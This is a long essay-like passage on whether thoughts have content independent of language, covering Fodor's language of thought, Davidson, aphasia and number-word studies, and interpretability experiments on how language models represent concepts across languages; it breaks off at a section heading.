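"The bridge is closed" and "Le pont est fermé" have no words in common, yet Marta would contradict herself if she asserted one and denied the other. W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that two ways of translating a whole language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other. If he was right, "the same content" is less definite than it appears. It is still definite enough for practical purposes, since Marta's French friend can hear "Le pont est fermé" and know to take the ferry.

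"Marta watched the man with binoculars" can mean that she used binoculars or that he was carrying them. Someone who says it usually knows which they mean, even if the listener doesn't. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that if people thought in ordinary language, their thoughts should be ambiguous too, and thoughts don't seem to be. Noam Chomsky had argued that language must be mainly for thinking, because ambiguity gets in the way of communication. Fedorenko and her colleagues reply that ambiguity helps speakers by letting them reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. But someone who thinks in English might give the words one grammatical structure as she thinks them, and then only the spoken or printed string would be ambiguous. Ambiguity therefore supports the view that a thought's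 content is more than a string of words, but leaves open whether people think in a language such as English.

Suppose Marta phones from the bridge and says "I am here", and the ferry owner says the same from his boat. The words and their rules are the same, but her statement is about Marta and the bridge, while his is about himself and the boat. To pass on what she said, he has to change the words to "She is there." David Kaplan called the sentence's fixed rule its *character* and what that rule yields on a given occasion its *content*. The character guarantees that anyone who says "I am here" speaks truly, but the content of Marta's statement could easily have been false, since she might have stayed at home.

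Thoughts seem to have the same feature. John Perry described following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only the thought "I am making a mess" made him stop and fix the sack. Rescorla (2023), in *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describes a view on which a mental word for "here" refers to different places as the thinker moves, while its character stays fixed. So the distinction between a vehicle and its content may apply to thought as well as speech.

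Edmund Husserl developed the wording claim into a general theory in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01). He distinguished three things: the physical expression, such as a sound or a mark on paper, the mental act that gives it meaning, and the meaning itself. When he judged that the three perpendiculars of a triangle meet at a point, his judging began and ended at particular times, but what he judged did not, and anyone else could judge the same thing. He compared a meaning to the colour red, which many strips of paper can share. He also held that someone can understand a statement without perceiving or picturing anything that confirms it. For example, Marta can understand "The bridge is closed" when she hears it on the phone. If she later sees the barrier, this "fulfils" the meaning, in Husserl's term, without changing it.

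Husserl also said that countless meanings have never been expressed, and that human beings could never express many of them. Translation does not prove this, because being able to express a meaning in different languages does not show that the meaning can exist without any language.

### Fodor's language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that people think in a mental language, often called Mentalese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, defenders of the view share two commitments. The first is that believing something means standing in the right psychological relation to a mental representation that means it. The second is that complex representations consist of simpler ones, whose meanings and arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. Marta's belief that the bridge is closed would involve a mental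 sentence containing a word for the bridge and another for being closed. When she reasons that she must take the ferry, one such sentence causes another. Mentalese has no sounds, and its words would be states of her brain.

One argument for the theory is based on *productivity*. There seems to be no longest thought. Marta can think that the bridge is closed, that her passenger doubts it is closed, and that the ferry owner hopes the passenger doubts it. A finite brain could form ever longer thoughts by combining a limited stock of parts according to rules.

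Another argument is based on *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that Marta trusts the ferry owner can also think that the ferry owner trusts Marta. Fodor explained this by proposing that both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. If thoughts had no parts, a person might be able to think one and not the other, just as a tourist with a phrase book can ask for the station without being able to say anything else about it.

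*Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) points out that "the systematicity of thought" may refer to people's thinking or to what they think. Fodor agreed that a structured content does not guarantee a structured vehicle (the mental representation that carries the content). He argued that people's *abilities* to think thoughts come in matching pairs, and that this needs a causal explanation. But maps have rearrangeable parts just as sentences do, and any map that can show the mill north of the bridge can also show the bridge north of the mill. Systematicity is therefore good evidence that the vehicles of thought have parts, but weaker evidence that they are sentences. Fodor's case for sentences is stronger for thoughts like "If the bridge is closed, then either the ferry is running or we are stuck", since maps and pictures have no obvious way to express "if" and "or".

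Fodor's third argument is about how a child learns her first language. To learn what "bridge" means, he thought, she has to form a hypothesis about which things people apply the word to, and check it against what they say. She can't form the hypothesis in the language she is learning, because she doesn't know that language yet. So she must already have a medium that can represent the things "bridge" applies to. If she had to learn that medium in the same way, she would need a further one, and so on. Fodor concluded that she is born with the first medium.

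If Fodor was right, nobody can learn a word for something she could not already represent, and Putnam doubted that evolution could have given us the concept of a carburettor. Fodor's argument also assumes that learning a word always means testing a hypothesis. A child might instead learn to recognise bridges through practice, as she learns to balance on a bicycle. She would still need perception, memory and some ability to sort things before she could speak, but these need not amount to a language.

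Critics also asked how anyone understands Mentalese, if understanding English requires translating it into Mentalese. Fodor compared the brain to a computer, which needs a program to translate a programmer's code into machine code but runs machine code directly. On this view, a thinker uses Mentalese without having to interpret it.

The theory therefore supports the language claim. Rey (1998) notes in *Language of thought* that such a code could exist in people who say they don't think in words, and even in chimpanzees. But the theory conflicts with the format claim, at least for reasoning. Fodor allowed that mental images exist alongside Mentalese, but he held that a belief playing an active part in someone's reasoning must involve an explicit mental representation of its content.

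Daniel Dennett objected with a story about the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helps an opponent predict the program's play, but no line of its code explicitly represents that thought. The reply in the encyclopedia is that a system can follow a rule built into its workings without representing the rule. Fodor's theory requires an explicit representation only if the system consults the rule as a step in its reasoning, and the chess program never does. This reply protects the theory, but it implies that the program's tendency is not a belief in Fodor's sense, even though we can use it to predict the program's moves as we would use a belief.

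### Thought modelled on speech

Several philosophers have held that speech comes first and that we understand thought through it. Wittgenstein wrote in section 329 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that when he thinks in language, no meanings go through his mind in addition to the words, because "the language is itself the vehicle of thought." He was rejecting the idea that thinking is a second, silent process that accompanies speech. On this view, Marta can say "The bridge is closed" and mean it without a separate, hidden act of meaning.

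The remark is about thinking *in language*, and Wittgenstein did not deny that people sometimes think without it. In the next section he imagines someone who tests a pen, makes a face and carries on writing with a gesture of resignation. Such a person might be said to have thought that the pen was blunt but would do. But Wittgenstein questioned how we decide *which* thought a wordless person had. William James had reported on a deaf man who said that, before he learned any language, he had wondered how the world began. Wittgenstein asked how the man could be sure that he had translated his wordless thought correctly.

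Wilfrid Sellars gave a more systematic account in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He imagined a community whose members can talk about public things and about what their words mean, but have no concept of inner thoughts. One of them, Jones, wants to explain why people behave intelligently even when they are silent. He proposes that speech is the end of a process that begins with inner episodes, which resemble speech and have meaning as speech does. He then teaches the others to report these episodes in themselves. If our own concept of thought works like Jones's theory, to call a thought "about the bridge" is to compare it to a sentence about the bridge. (Sellars took a sentence's meaning to be its role in a language, an idea from which conceptual-role theories of content developed.)

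Roderick Chisholm objected in letters to Sellars that thoughts would be about things even without language, while marks on paper would be about nothing without thoughts. The two positions are closer than they look, because Sellars was explaining how people come to have the *concept* of a thought's content, which doesn't imply that the content itself depends on speech. In his story, Jones's neighbours had thoughts before Jones proposed his theory, just as there were germs before anyone had a theory of germs. Sellars later accepted that animals have simpler representational states.

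Donald Davidson did argue that thoughts themselves require speech. His essay "Thought and Talk" (1975) runs roughly as follows:

1. To have a belief, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp the difference between what it takes to be true and what is true, which means that it must have the concept of belief.
3. It can come to grasp this difference only by interpreting what others say.
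4. So only a creature that interprets the speech of others has beliefs.

The third step rests on how interpretation works. If Marta's passenger looks at the barrier and says "The bridge is open", Marta must decide whether he uses "open" in an unusual way or is wrong about the bridge. She needs the idea of a false belief to make sense of him. Davidson thought that only the need to interpret what others say would force anyone to form this idea.

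Davidson also argued that without speech there is often no fact about what a belief's content is. For example, a dog may seem to know that its master is home, and its master may be both Mr Smith and the president of a bank. Davidson saw no way to settle, or even make sense of, whether the dog knows that Mr Smith is home or that the president of the bank is. If a person had the belief, their words would help settle the question.

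### Being wrong and knowing that one can be wrong

Critics mostly reject Davidson's first step. Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), argued that a creature can represent the world wrongly without a concept of representation or error. A dog that digs for its bone in the wrong place is mistaken about where the bone is. Davidson's argument also requires the dog to know that it could be mistaken.

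Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) tested whether infants can reason logically before they can put that reasoning into words. Infants of 12 and 19 months saw a cup scoop up one of two objects whose tops looked the same, so they couldn't tell which one it held. When the other object appeared, they had enough information to work out the cup's contents by elimination. They looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. However, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, mention studies in which children as old as two and a half failed simple "either/or" problems, perhaps because the tasks also demand a lot of attention and memory.

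Animals pass similar tests. Some great apes, shown that one of two cups is empty, choose the other. They may be making a deduction or simply avoiding the empty cup. Fedorenko and her co-authors also cite problem-solving in crows, elephants and cephalopods. Robert Hampton (2001) let rhesus monkeys decline some memory tests, and they did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. The monkeys seem to register how likely they are to be wrong. This also casts doubt on Davidson's third step, since no monkey interprets speech.

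Davidson had replies to evidence of this kind. He distinguished being startled from being surprised. Surprise, in his view, requires noticing that an earlier belief was false, and longer looking does not prove that an infant has noticed this. He also accepted that we may have no better way to explain an animal's behaviour than to credit it with beliefs, but he did not think this showed that the animal has them. He wrote that someone who knew nothing of engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile's behaviour by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane.

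These replies may protect his definition of "belief", but they do less to support the general claim that content depends on speech. If an infant's state represents one of two objects as being in the cup, and is inaccurate when the cup holds the other, then it has content whether or not it counts as a belief. That supports the view that content is separate from words, at least for simple contents. Davidson's question about Mr Smith still limits what the evidence shows, because looking times can't reveal how an infant thinks of the object. They therefore support attributing coarse-grained content to infants but provide little evidence about the fine-grained kind that Frege wanted.

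### Evidence from aphasia and brain imaging

Studies of adults offer a more direct test, because many kinds of reasoning that philosophers have tied to language can be studied without it. Fedorenko and colleagues review research on the *language network*, a set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. These areas respond when a person listens, reads, speaks or writes, and they also respond to signed languages. They show little activity during arithmetic, logic puzzles, memory tasks and reasoning about other people's beliefs, when other areas are active instead.

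Evidence that a person can think without the language network comes from people with severe *aphasia*, a loss of language through brain damage. Brain scans alone can't show this. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men who could not use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still calculate, and they kept track of the order of the numbers in a subtraction. According to the 2024 review, other people with severe aphasia can work out causes, navigate, plan, and understand what someone else believes.

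Logic is a harder case, since "if", "not" and "or" look like features of language. Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults, of whom between 17 and 23 did each logic task. In one task, people saw a list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule. In another, they judged short deductions, some harder than others. In a third, they picked the odd one out among four patterns. The table gives the language network's extra response when each task became more demanding, and its ordinary response to sentences for comparison.

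| Comparison | Extra response (% signal change) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against lists of made-up words | 1.55 | below .0001 |
| Finding a rule against applying one | 0.26 | .02 |
| Harder against easier deductions | −0.04 | .71 |
| Harder against easier patterns | 0.15 | .12 |

The deductions were in words, so the language network responded strongly to all of them, but its response did not increase when the logic was harder. The same study included two men with severe aphasia, aged 78 and 50, who scored near chance on grammatical tests and had trouble understanding sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin." They found 19 of 25 rules and 39 of 40 rules, respectively, and their scores were not significantly different from those of 40 people of similar age. On a test of completing patterns, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

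These results are strong evidence for the language claim in adults, though they come from only two people. Neither man did the deduction task, because it uses sentences, and completing patterns takes both deduction and guesswork. Both had spoken English for decades before their brain damage, so they may have learned through language to think in ways that no longer require it.

Activity in the brain's language network during a task does not prove that the task requires language. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, making sense of pictured events engaged the language network in healthy adults, but two people with severe aphasia could still do the task. Neither could name any of 60 pictured objects aloud, and one could write only 2 of the names.

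Larger studies of stroke patients, however, seem to link impaired language to impaired reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 people with aphasia and 23 without it, all of whom had had a left-hemisphere stroke. When they had to arrange pictures into a story, those with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. When they only had to spot what was missing from a picture, which takes less reasoning, the scores were 49% and 69%, a difference that was not significant after adjusting for age, education and the size of the damage.

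Kean and colleagues respond that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas as well as the language network, so poor language and poor reasoning can occur together without one causing the other. The damage was more than four times as large in the group with aphasia, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. More of that group fell in the clinically impaired range on the missing-parts task (19%) than on the story task (14%), which does not suggest a special problem with reasoning. People may also narrate a picture story to themselves if they can, and losing that useful method would lower their scores even if it were not the only one.

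Fedorenko and colleagues also note the reverse pattern in people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability but often leaves language nearly typical. So even in people, fluent speech is an imperfect guide to how well someone reasons.

### Number words and the effects of learning a language

The best evidence that the content of some thoughts depends on language comes from research on exact numbers. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In a 2008 study by Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson, Pirahã adults saw a row of spools of thread and had to lay out the same number of balloons. They did this well when they could pair each balloon with a spool. When the experimenter hid the spools or dropped them one at a time into a can, the adults made more mistakes as the numbers grew. The Pirahã seem to understand what it means for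 two groups to match exactly, but to lack a way of keeping an exact number in mind.

That might be because Pirahã life seldom calls for counting. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) therefore studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed, but held jobs and used money. They communicated with their own gestures. When they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, they were often wrong for numbers above three, even though they lived among people who count.

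These findings count against the language claim for one kind of content, at least regarding how people *acquire* it. They don't show that someone who has learned to count needs words each time she thinks of nine. The men in Varley's study worked with numerals, and Fedorenko and colleagues point out that "9" represents a number as exactly as "nine" does without engaging the language network. A learner seems to need a symbol that other people have already devised, usually a number word.

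Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, extend this point to much of human thought. They argue that vocabularies contain distinctions few people would invent for themselves, and that having separate brain areas for language and thinking does not show that thinking is independent of language. Vision has its own brain areas too, yet hearing a word can help people see an object they would otherwise miss. In experiments, people learn categories more easily if the categories have names. Baldo's team studied a deaf woman known as Chelsea, who first encountered language at 32. She did well on many visual and spatial tests but badly on those that required reasoning. But a person who grows up without language also misses most of what others could have taught her, so such cases can't show whether the difference comes from lacking words or from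 lacking the information they carry.

Lupyan and colleagues accept that people need not think in language. Kean and colleagues accept that language helps people learn logical and relational ideas, but say this doesn't mean people think in language, any more than learning by sight means they think with their visual system. The two groups still disagree, mostly about how much of human thought people could have developed without language. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, makes the stronger claim that language creates thoughts and serves mainly for communicating with oneself. This claim makes it hard to explain how men who cannot follow a simple sentence can find the rules behind lists of numbers.

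None of this research establishes the format claim. The men with aphasia may have reasoned in Mentalese. Kean and colleagues think perhaps the most promising account is a version of Mentalese in which mental symbols combine like the instructions in a computer program and carry probabilities. They also describe a rival theory in which people build something like a spatial model of a problem and inspect it. Better evidence for the format claim comes from navigation. Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats find their way using cognitive maps, and the idea has gained many supporters through later studies of behaviour and the brain. If a rat's brain represents where the food is with something like a map, at least some contents don't need a sentence-like vehicle. It is much less clear that a map could carry the thought that the bridge is closed unless the council has changed its mind. A language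 model's activations, which look like neither sentences nor maps, may be another kind of vehicle, and researchers can test whether an English sentence and its French translation produce the same activations.

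## Language models: the same concept in different languages

A language model computes different activations for "The bridge is closed" and "Le pont est fermé", if only because the sentences consist of different tokens. But the two sets of activations could share a part that represents the closed bridge in either language. If a model has and uses such a part, it has a state for the content that is distinct from its states for the words. Researchers have mostly looked for shared parts using single words such as "book" and "lemon", which are easier to control than whole sentences.

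### Swapping the language or the concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran an early test using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, an openly available model with 32 layers and about seven billion weights. They gave it pairs of prompts. One prompt listed five German words with their Italian translations, then gave the German word for "book" and an opening quotation mark where the Italian word should go. The other used the same layout for French and Chinese, with the French word for "lemon" as the word to translate.

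The researchers took the activation for the final quotation mark at one layer of the German-to-Italian run and copied it into the same place in the French-to-Chinese run. They repeated this for every layer and found that the model's answer depended on the layer. They used 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 concepts on the German side and 38 on the French side.

| Layer of the copied activation | Typical answer | Concept comes from | Language comes from |
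|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | French-to-Chinese prompt | French-to-Chinese prompt |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | French-to-Chinese prompt | German-to-Italian prompt |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | German-to-Italian prompt | German-to-Italian prompt |

When the activation comes from layers 12 to 16, the model gives the Italian word for "lemon", which neither prompt calls for. At those layers, the activation at the quotation mark seems to carry the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept, which arrives a few layers later. Before layer 12, the activation carries almost nothing about the task. Even when Dumas and colleagues copied an activation from these early layers of a prompt made of random words in random languages, the model still translated "lemon" into Chinese.

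They could also change the concept and keep the language. This time they replaced the activations for the French word with those for the German word itself, from a chosen layer up to the last. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a very high probability to the Chinese word for "book".

The researchers measured these probabilities by adding them up over every word that a multilingual dictionary lists for a concept, and they plotted the total at each layer. "Commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count as French for "shop". A model that could not tell a *magasin* from a *boutique* would do as well as one that could, so the score tests only for coarse-grained content.

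### Why averaging tests the claim

These swaps don't show that the model has a single state for "book", because we would expect the same results if it had a German concept of a book, a French one and so on, with a separate route from each language to every other. With ten languages, the model would need 90 such routes, whereas a shared concept would need only ten, one into each output language.

Dumas and colleagues used an average to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose the activation for a word is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

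activation(book, German) = z(book) + z(German)

The average over *k* languages is then

z(book) + [z(language₁) + z(language₂) + … + z(languageₖ)] / k

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged and blends the language parts. If concept and language don't combine as a sum, the average jumbles different states, and the model should translate it badly.

The researchers averaged the activations for one concept over prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than it had with activations from German alone. Averaging over five different sets of German-to-Italian examples did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the averaging to a majority vote, in which the other languages make up for one that the model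 processes poorly. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, which is ten times larger, and Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual.

One of the five source languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so the average included some information about the word the model had to produce. In a further experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by averaging states from languages other than English and putting the result into a prompt for a dictionary definition in English. The model's definitions were about as close to those in a real dictionary as the ones it wrote when it saw the English word, or closer.

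This is good evidence that the model can use a concept's state without using any one language's word for the concept. It is weaker evidence that each concept has exactly one state, since several language-specific states that lie close together would also have a usable average. The concepts also came from a list of 200 picturable English words, nearly all with ready translations. Dumas and colleagues did not test words like the German *Waldeinsamkeit* (the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature), or anything as complex as the belief that a bridge is closed.

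### The opposite of "small"

The following year, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described a similar result in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers had trained a second network to break the model's activations down into *features*, patterns of activity that each tend to occur with one recognisable thing, such as small size or French text. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered features for largeness. Other features then produced the word for "large" in the language of the question.

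The researchers also edited these parts separately. When they replaced the features for oppositeness with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced smallness with heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the features that register the language changed the language of the answer. But the synonym edit worked only when they made the new features about four to six times as strong as normal, so the edit may not closely match anything the model does on its own. The languages also shared features only partly. Of 27 features in the groups the researchers had labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 substantially influenced the answer in all three.

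Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The company takes this as a sign of a universal "language of thought". Shared features for "small", "large" and "opposite" would give a model a common vocabulary, but Jerry Fodor's language of thought, or Mentalese, also needs a way to arrange its words, so that the thought that Marta trusts the ferry owner differs from the thought that he trusts her.

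There are doubts about the method too. Anthropic says it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of its findings may be artifacts of the tools. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which similar methods found interpretable features even in untrained models, and found different features from one training run to the next.

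Boguraev and colleagues used another method to look for shared grammar. In English, "The man near the cabinet" needs "is" and "The men near the cabinet" needs "are". They used such pairs to find a single direction in a model's activations that controls the choice of verb. They then changed the activations along that direction while the model processed another language, such as Italian or Bulgarian. They studied three grammatical constructions, four models and 15 languages, though not every construction in every language. The changes consistently affected the other languages, and did so significantly more than in control tests, such as one that paired the sentences with unrelated words. This result concerns grammatical number rather than a concept like "book", but it also shows that a model can use one state in several languages.

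The effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar, so sharing is a matter of degree. Sharing may also depend on the task. In Dumas and colleagues' translation test, the output language entered the activation before the concept did. They note that Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports shared circuits, and finds that altering a small set of features in the final layers can change the output language. A model might represent the output language early but convert the concept into a word of that language only at the end.

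### The lean towards English

Several studies have found that the shared states are closer to English than to other languages. If concepts were fully separate from languages, the states would be equally close to all languages.

Many of these studies use the *logit lens*, which takes the step that turns a model's last vector into word probabilities and applies it to vectors from the middle layers. This is possible because the vectors all have the same number of dimensions, as *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) explains. The result is roughly the word the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Chris Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that on simple tasks in other languages, the middle layers of Llama 2 models give an English word before the later layers give the word in the right language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found the same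 for words that carry much of the meaning in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences.

The lens can only return items from the model's vocabulary, so it would show even a state that belonged to no language as a word in some language. In a model trained mostly on English, that word would probably be English. Schut and colleagues also have evidence that does not rely on the lens. They steered models by adding a vector to the activations, and this worked better when they computed the vector from English text than from text in the language of the input and output. If the shared states were neutral between languages, the language of that text should make no difference. But the models may simply process English better, which would make the English vector more accurate.

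Anthropic's researchers took a middle position on Claude 3.5 Haiku, finding that its multilingual features are shared across languages but often have stronger direct connections to English words, which makes English the default output. Similarly, someone who grew up speaking English and learned French later may think of "bridge" before "pont", but this alone does not make her idea of a bridge an English word.

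English would matter more if it shaped the concepts themselves. French distinguishes a *fleuve*, which flows into the sea, from a *rivière*, which flows into another river, and English calls both rivers. If a model's activations for a French text lost this distinction in the middle layers, English would be affecting the content as well as the words. An English word from the logit lens can't show whether this happens, because "river" would appear either way.

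Languages overlap with one another as well. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied eight Germanic and Romance languages, which make 28 pairs, in three models. For each pair, they took words and their translations and averaged the differences between the vectors the model uses to score those words as outputs. This gives a direction from English to French, say. They then measured the overlap between two directions *u* and *v* as

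uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ records how the vectors for the whole vocabulary vary together. Using its inverse corrects for overlap that arises only because some entries tend to rise and fall together across the vocabulary. A value near zero means that the two directions are nearly independent.

Most pairs of directions with no language in common had values near zero, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Marinov and colleagues conclude that languages are "largely separable but not independent". Adding a direction to the activations shifted the odds of the model's next words but gave little control over the text it then wrote.

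Their study compares languages with each other and does not test whether the state for "book" is separate from every language. It does suggest that describing the state as a concept part plus a language part is only an approximation. Since the language parts overlap, a change meant to affect only Portuguese could also affect how the model handles Spanish.

### Who did what to whom

Two sentences can contain the same words but differ in content. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) tested whether models and brains register such differences in the same way in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. (The first author is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) Thirty people read 108 sentences four times each in a brain scanner. The sentences came in six sets of 18 that used similar words. One set included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director"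 and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment."

For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were. They did the same with each computer model's vectors for the sentences, then checked whether the pairs most alike in the brain were also most alike in the model. They tested eight transformer models and 11 other methods. One simple method averaged the vectors of the words and ignored their order. Another turned each sentence into a graph of its meaning, and a third sorted the words by their role in the event before comparing them.

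Across all 5,778 pairs, every method matched the brain to some degree, because sentences on different topics use different words. The 918 pairs within the six sets were harder. For these pairs, the table gives each method's correlation with activity in the brain's language network and with the judgements of about 500 people online, who rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The transformer row covers the five models the researchers had chosen for their main comparison.

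| Method | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer models (mean of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked for a rating | | 0.838 |

A negative correlation means that the pairs a method places close together tend to be further apart in the brain. The negative correlation came mainly from the sentences with swapped roles. Both the averaged word vectors and the vectors from an OpenAI transformer model placed these sentences closer together than the online raters did.

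The brain results are hard to interpret as a test of meaning, because the raters' judgements barely correlated with the brain activity on these pairs. Fodor and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the tasks were too different, since the people in the scanner saw one sentence at a time and did not compare them. If the raters understood the sentences, a model's poor match with brain activity is not enough to show that it missed their meaning. Editors at the journal eLife reviewed an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), and found its evidence solid, but noted that the sentences were highly controlled.

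GPT-4's ratings matched people's better than any other method did. The method that sorts words by role also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles, so at least one transformer could identify who had brought what to whom. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine information about roles into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does. They stress that they have not shown that transformers fail to represent roles. For Llama 3, they averaged all the tokens' last-layer activations, and the model itself may never use that average. All the models they tested are well behind the leading ones of 2026.

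Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, looked for roles in separate parts of four models, the largest with eight billion weights. They first compared "The lawyer saved the author" with two other sentences. "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same meaning, while "The author saved the lawyer" has the same words but the opposite roles. In all four models, the activations for the swapped sentence were closer to those for the original, whereas people rated the passive sentence as closer. The passive adds the words "was" and "by", which may explain part of the difference.

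In a second experiment, the researchers used 1,200 sentences with 12 different structures and trained classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same roles, meaning who did what to whom. They found only limited evidence of roles in the activations that pass from layer to layer. But some *attention heads*, the components that determine how much information each token takes from the others, captured the roles reliably across grammatical structures. The models could extract the roles, but this had little effect on how similar their sentence representations were overall.

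Suppose, for example, that the vector for a sentence has 100 entries, each either 1 or −1, and that swapping the roles changes the sign of just one. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Here it is (99 − 1)/100, or 0.98. Yet the rest of the model could use the one entry that differs to answer correctly every time it is asked who brought the equipment.

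A similarity score therefore shows how much of the representation a difference takes up, but not whether the model uses that difference. A high score for an English sentence and its French translation might reflect only a shared topic. An intervention is more informative about content. If changing only the entry for the roles made the model name the director instead of the cameraman, that would be evidence that the model uses the entry to keep track of who did what.

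### Independence from one language

The patching experiments support the wording claim for some simple concepts in language models, since the state for "book" does not depend on the German or the French word. They do not establish the language claim, that a thinker could have the content without any public language, because a state that works with five languages may still be one that only a system trained on language could have.

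Researchers tested the language claim in people by studying infants who could not yet speak and adults who had lost most of their language. A model trained only on text has no equivalent of the infant, because without the text it would not be trained. A closer parallel would be a model trained only on images, if its states matched those of a text model.

A researcher could create an equivalent of aphasia in a model by disabling the features tied to particular languages, then test whether the model could still find the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, as the two men with severe aphasia did. Success would show that the model can reason without those features. But the model would still have acquired its abilities from text, just as the men may have acquired some of theirs through the English they once spoke.

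A state shared across languages also may not be connected to anything outside them. The words for "book" appear near the words for "read", "page" and "library" in English, French and Chinese. A model could learn one state from this common pattern, but that would not settle whether the state is about books.

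## Language models: content that is used but not stated

In the translation experiments, the model used its state for "book" to write a word for a book. Marta's case was harder, because she seemed to be acting on an unstated belief when she turned off the road while talking about something else, and nobody could check whether she had that belief at the time. With a language model, researchers can look for a state that it uses while writing about something else, then change that state to see what happens.

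### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which turns vectors from the middle layers into words, assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Earlier layers don't, so it often returns gibberish for them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the difference in coordinates with a method called the Jacobian lens. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

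The method starts from a small change to an activation. Each layer builds on the one before, and attention passes information forward, so the change alters the model's final vectors for that token and for later ones. If raising one number in the activation by 0.01 raises some number in a final vector by 0.02, the sensitivity is 2. A Jacobian is the table of all such sensitivities. The researchers computed Jacobians for a thousand passages of ordinary text and averaged them:

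J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h(final, t′) is the final vector for the same token or a later one. The average covers all passages and all such pairs of positions. Each layer has its own table.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and turn the result into a score for every token, the same way the model turns its last vector into scores. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

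The averaging matters because one state can have different effects in different texts. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a state for spiders makes the model more likely to write "8". Across a thousand unrelated passages, the same state would mostly make "spider" more likely. The average reflects this general tendency rather than the effect specific to one sentence, so the lens lists "spider".

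The interesting lists come from the middle layers. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they give the word the model is about to write.

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, which is more directions than an activation has numbers. Some mixture of them may therefore reproduce any activation exactly, so finding one means little. Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative amounts. They call the set of activations that these mixtures can produce the *J-space*. The closest allowed mixture to a given activation is its J-space part, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

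The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, a measure of how much activations differ from one another. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, warns that this does not mean the J-space holds a tenth of the model's information.

### Soccer and rugby

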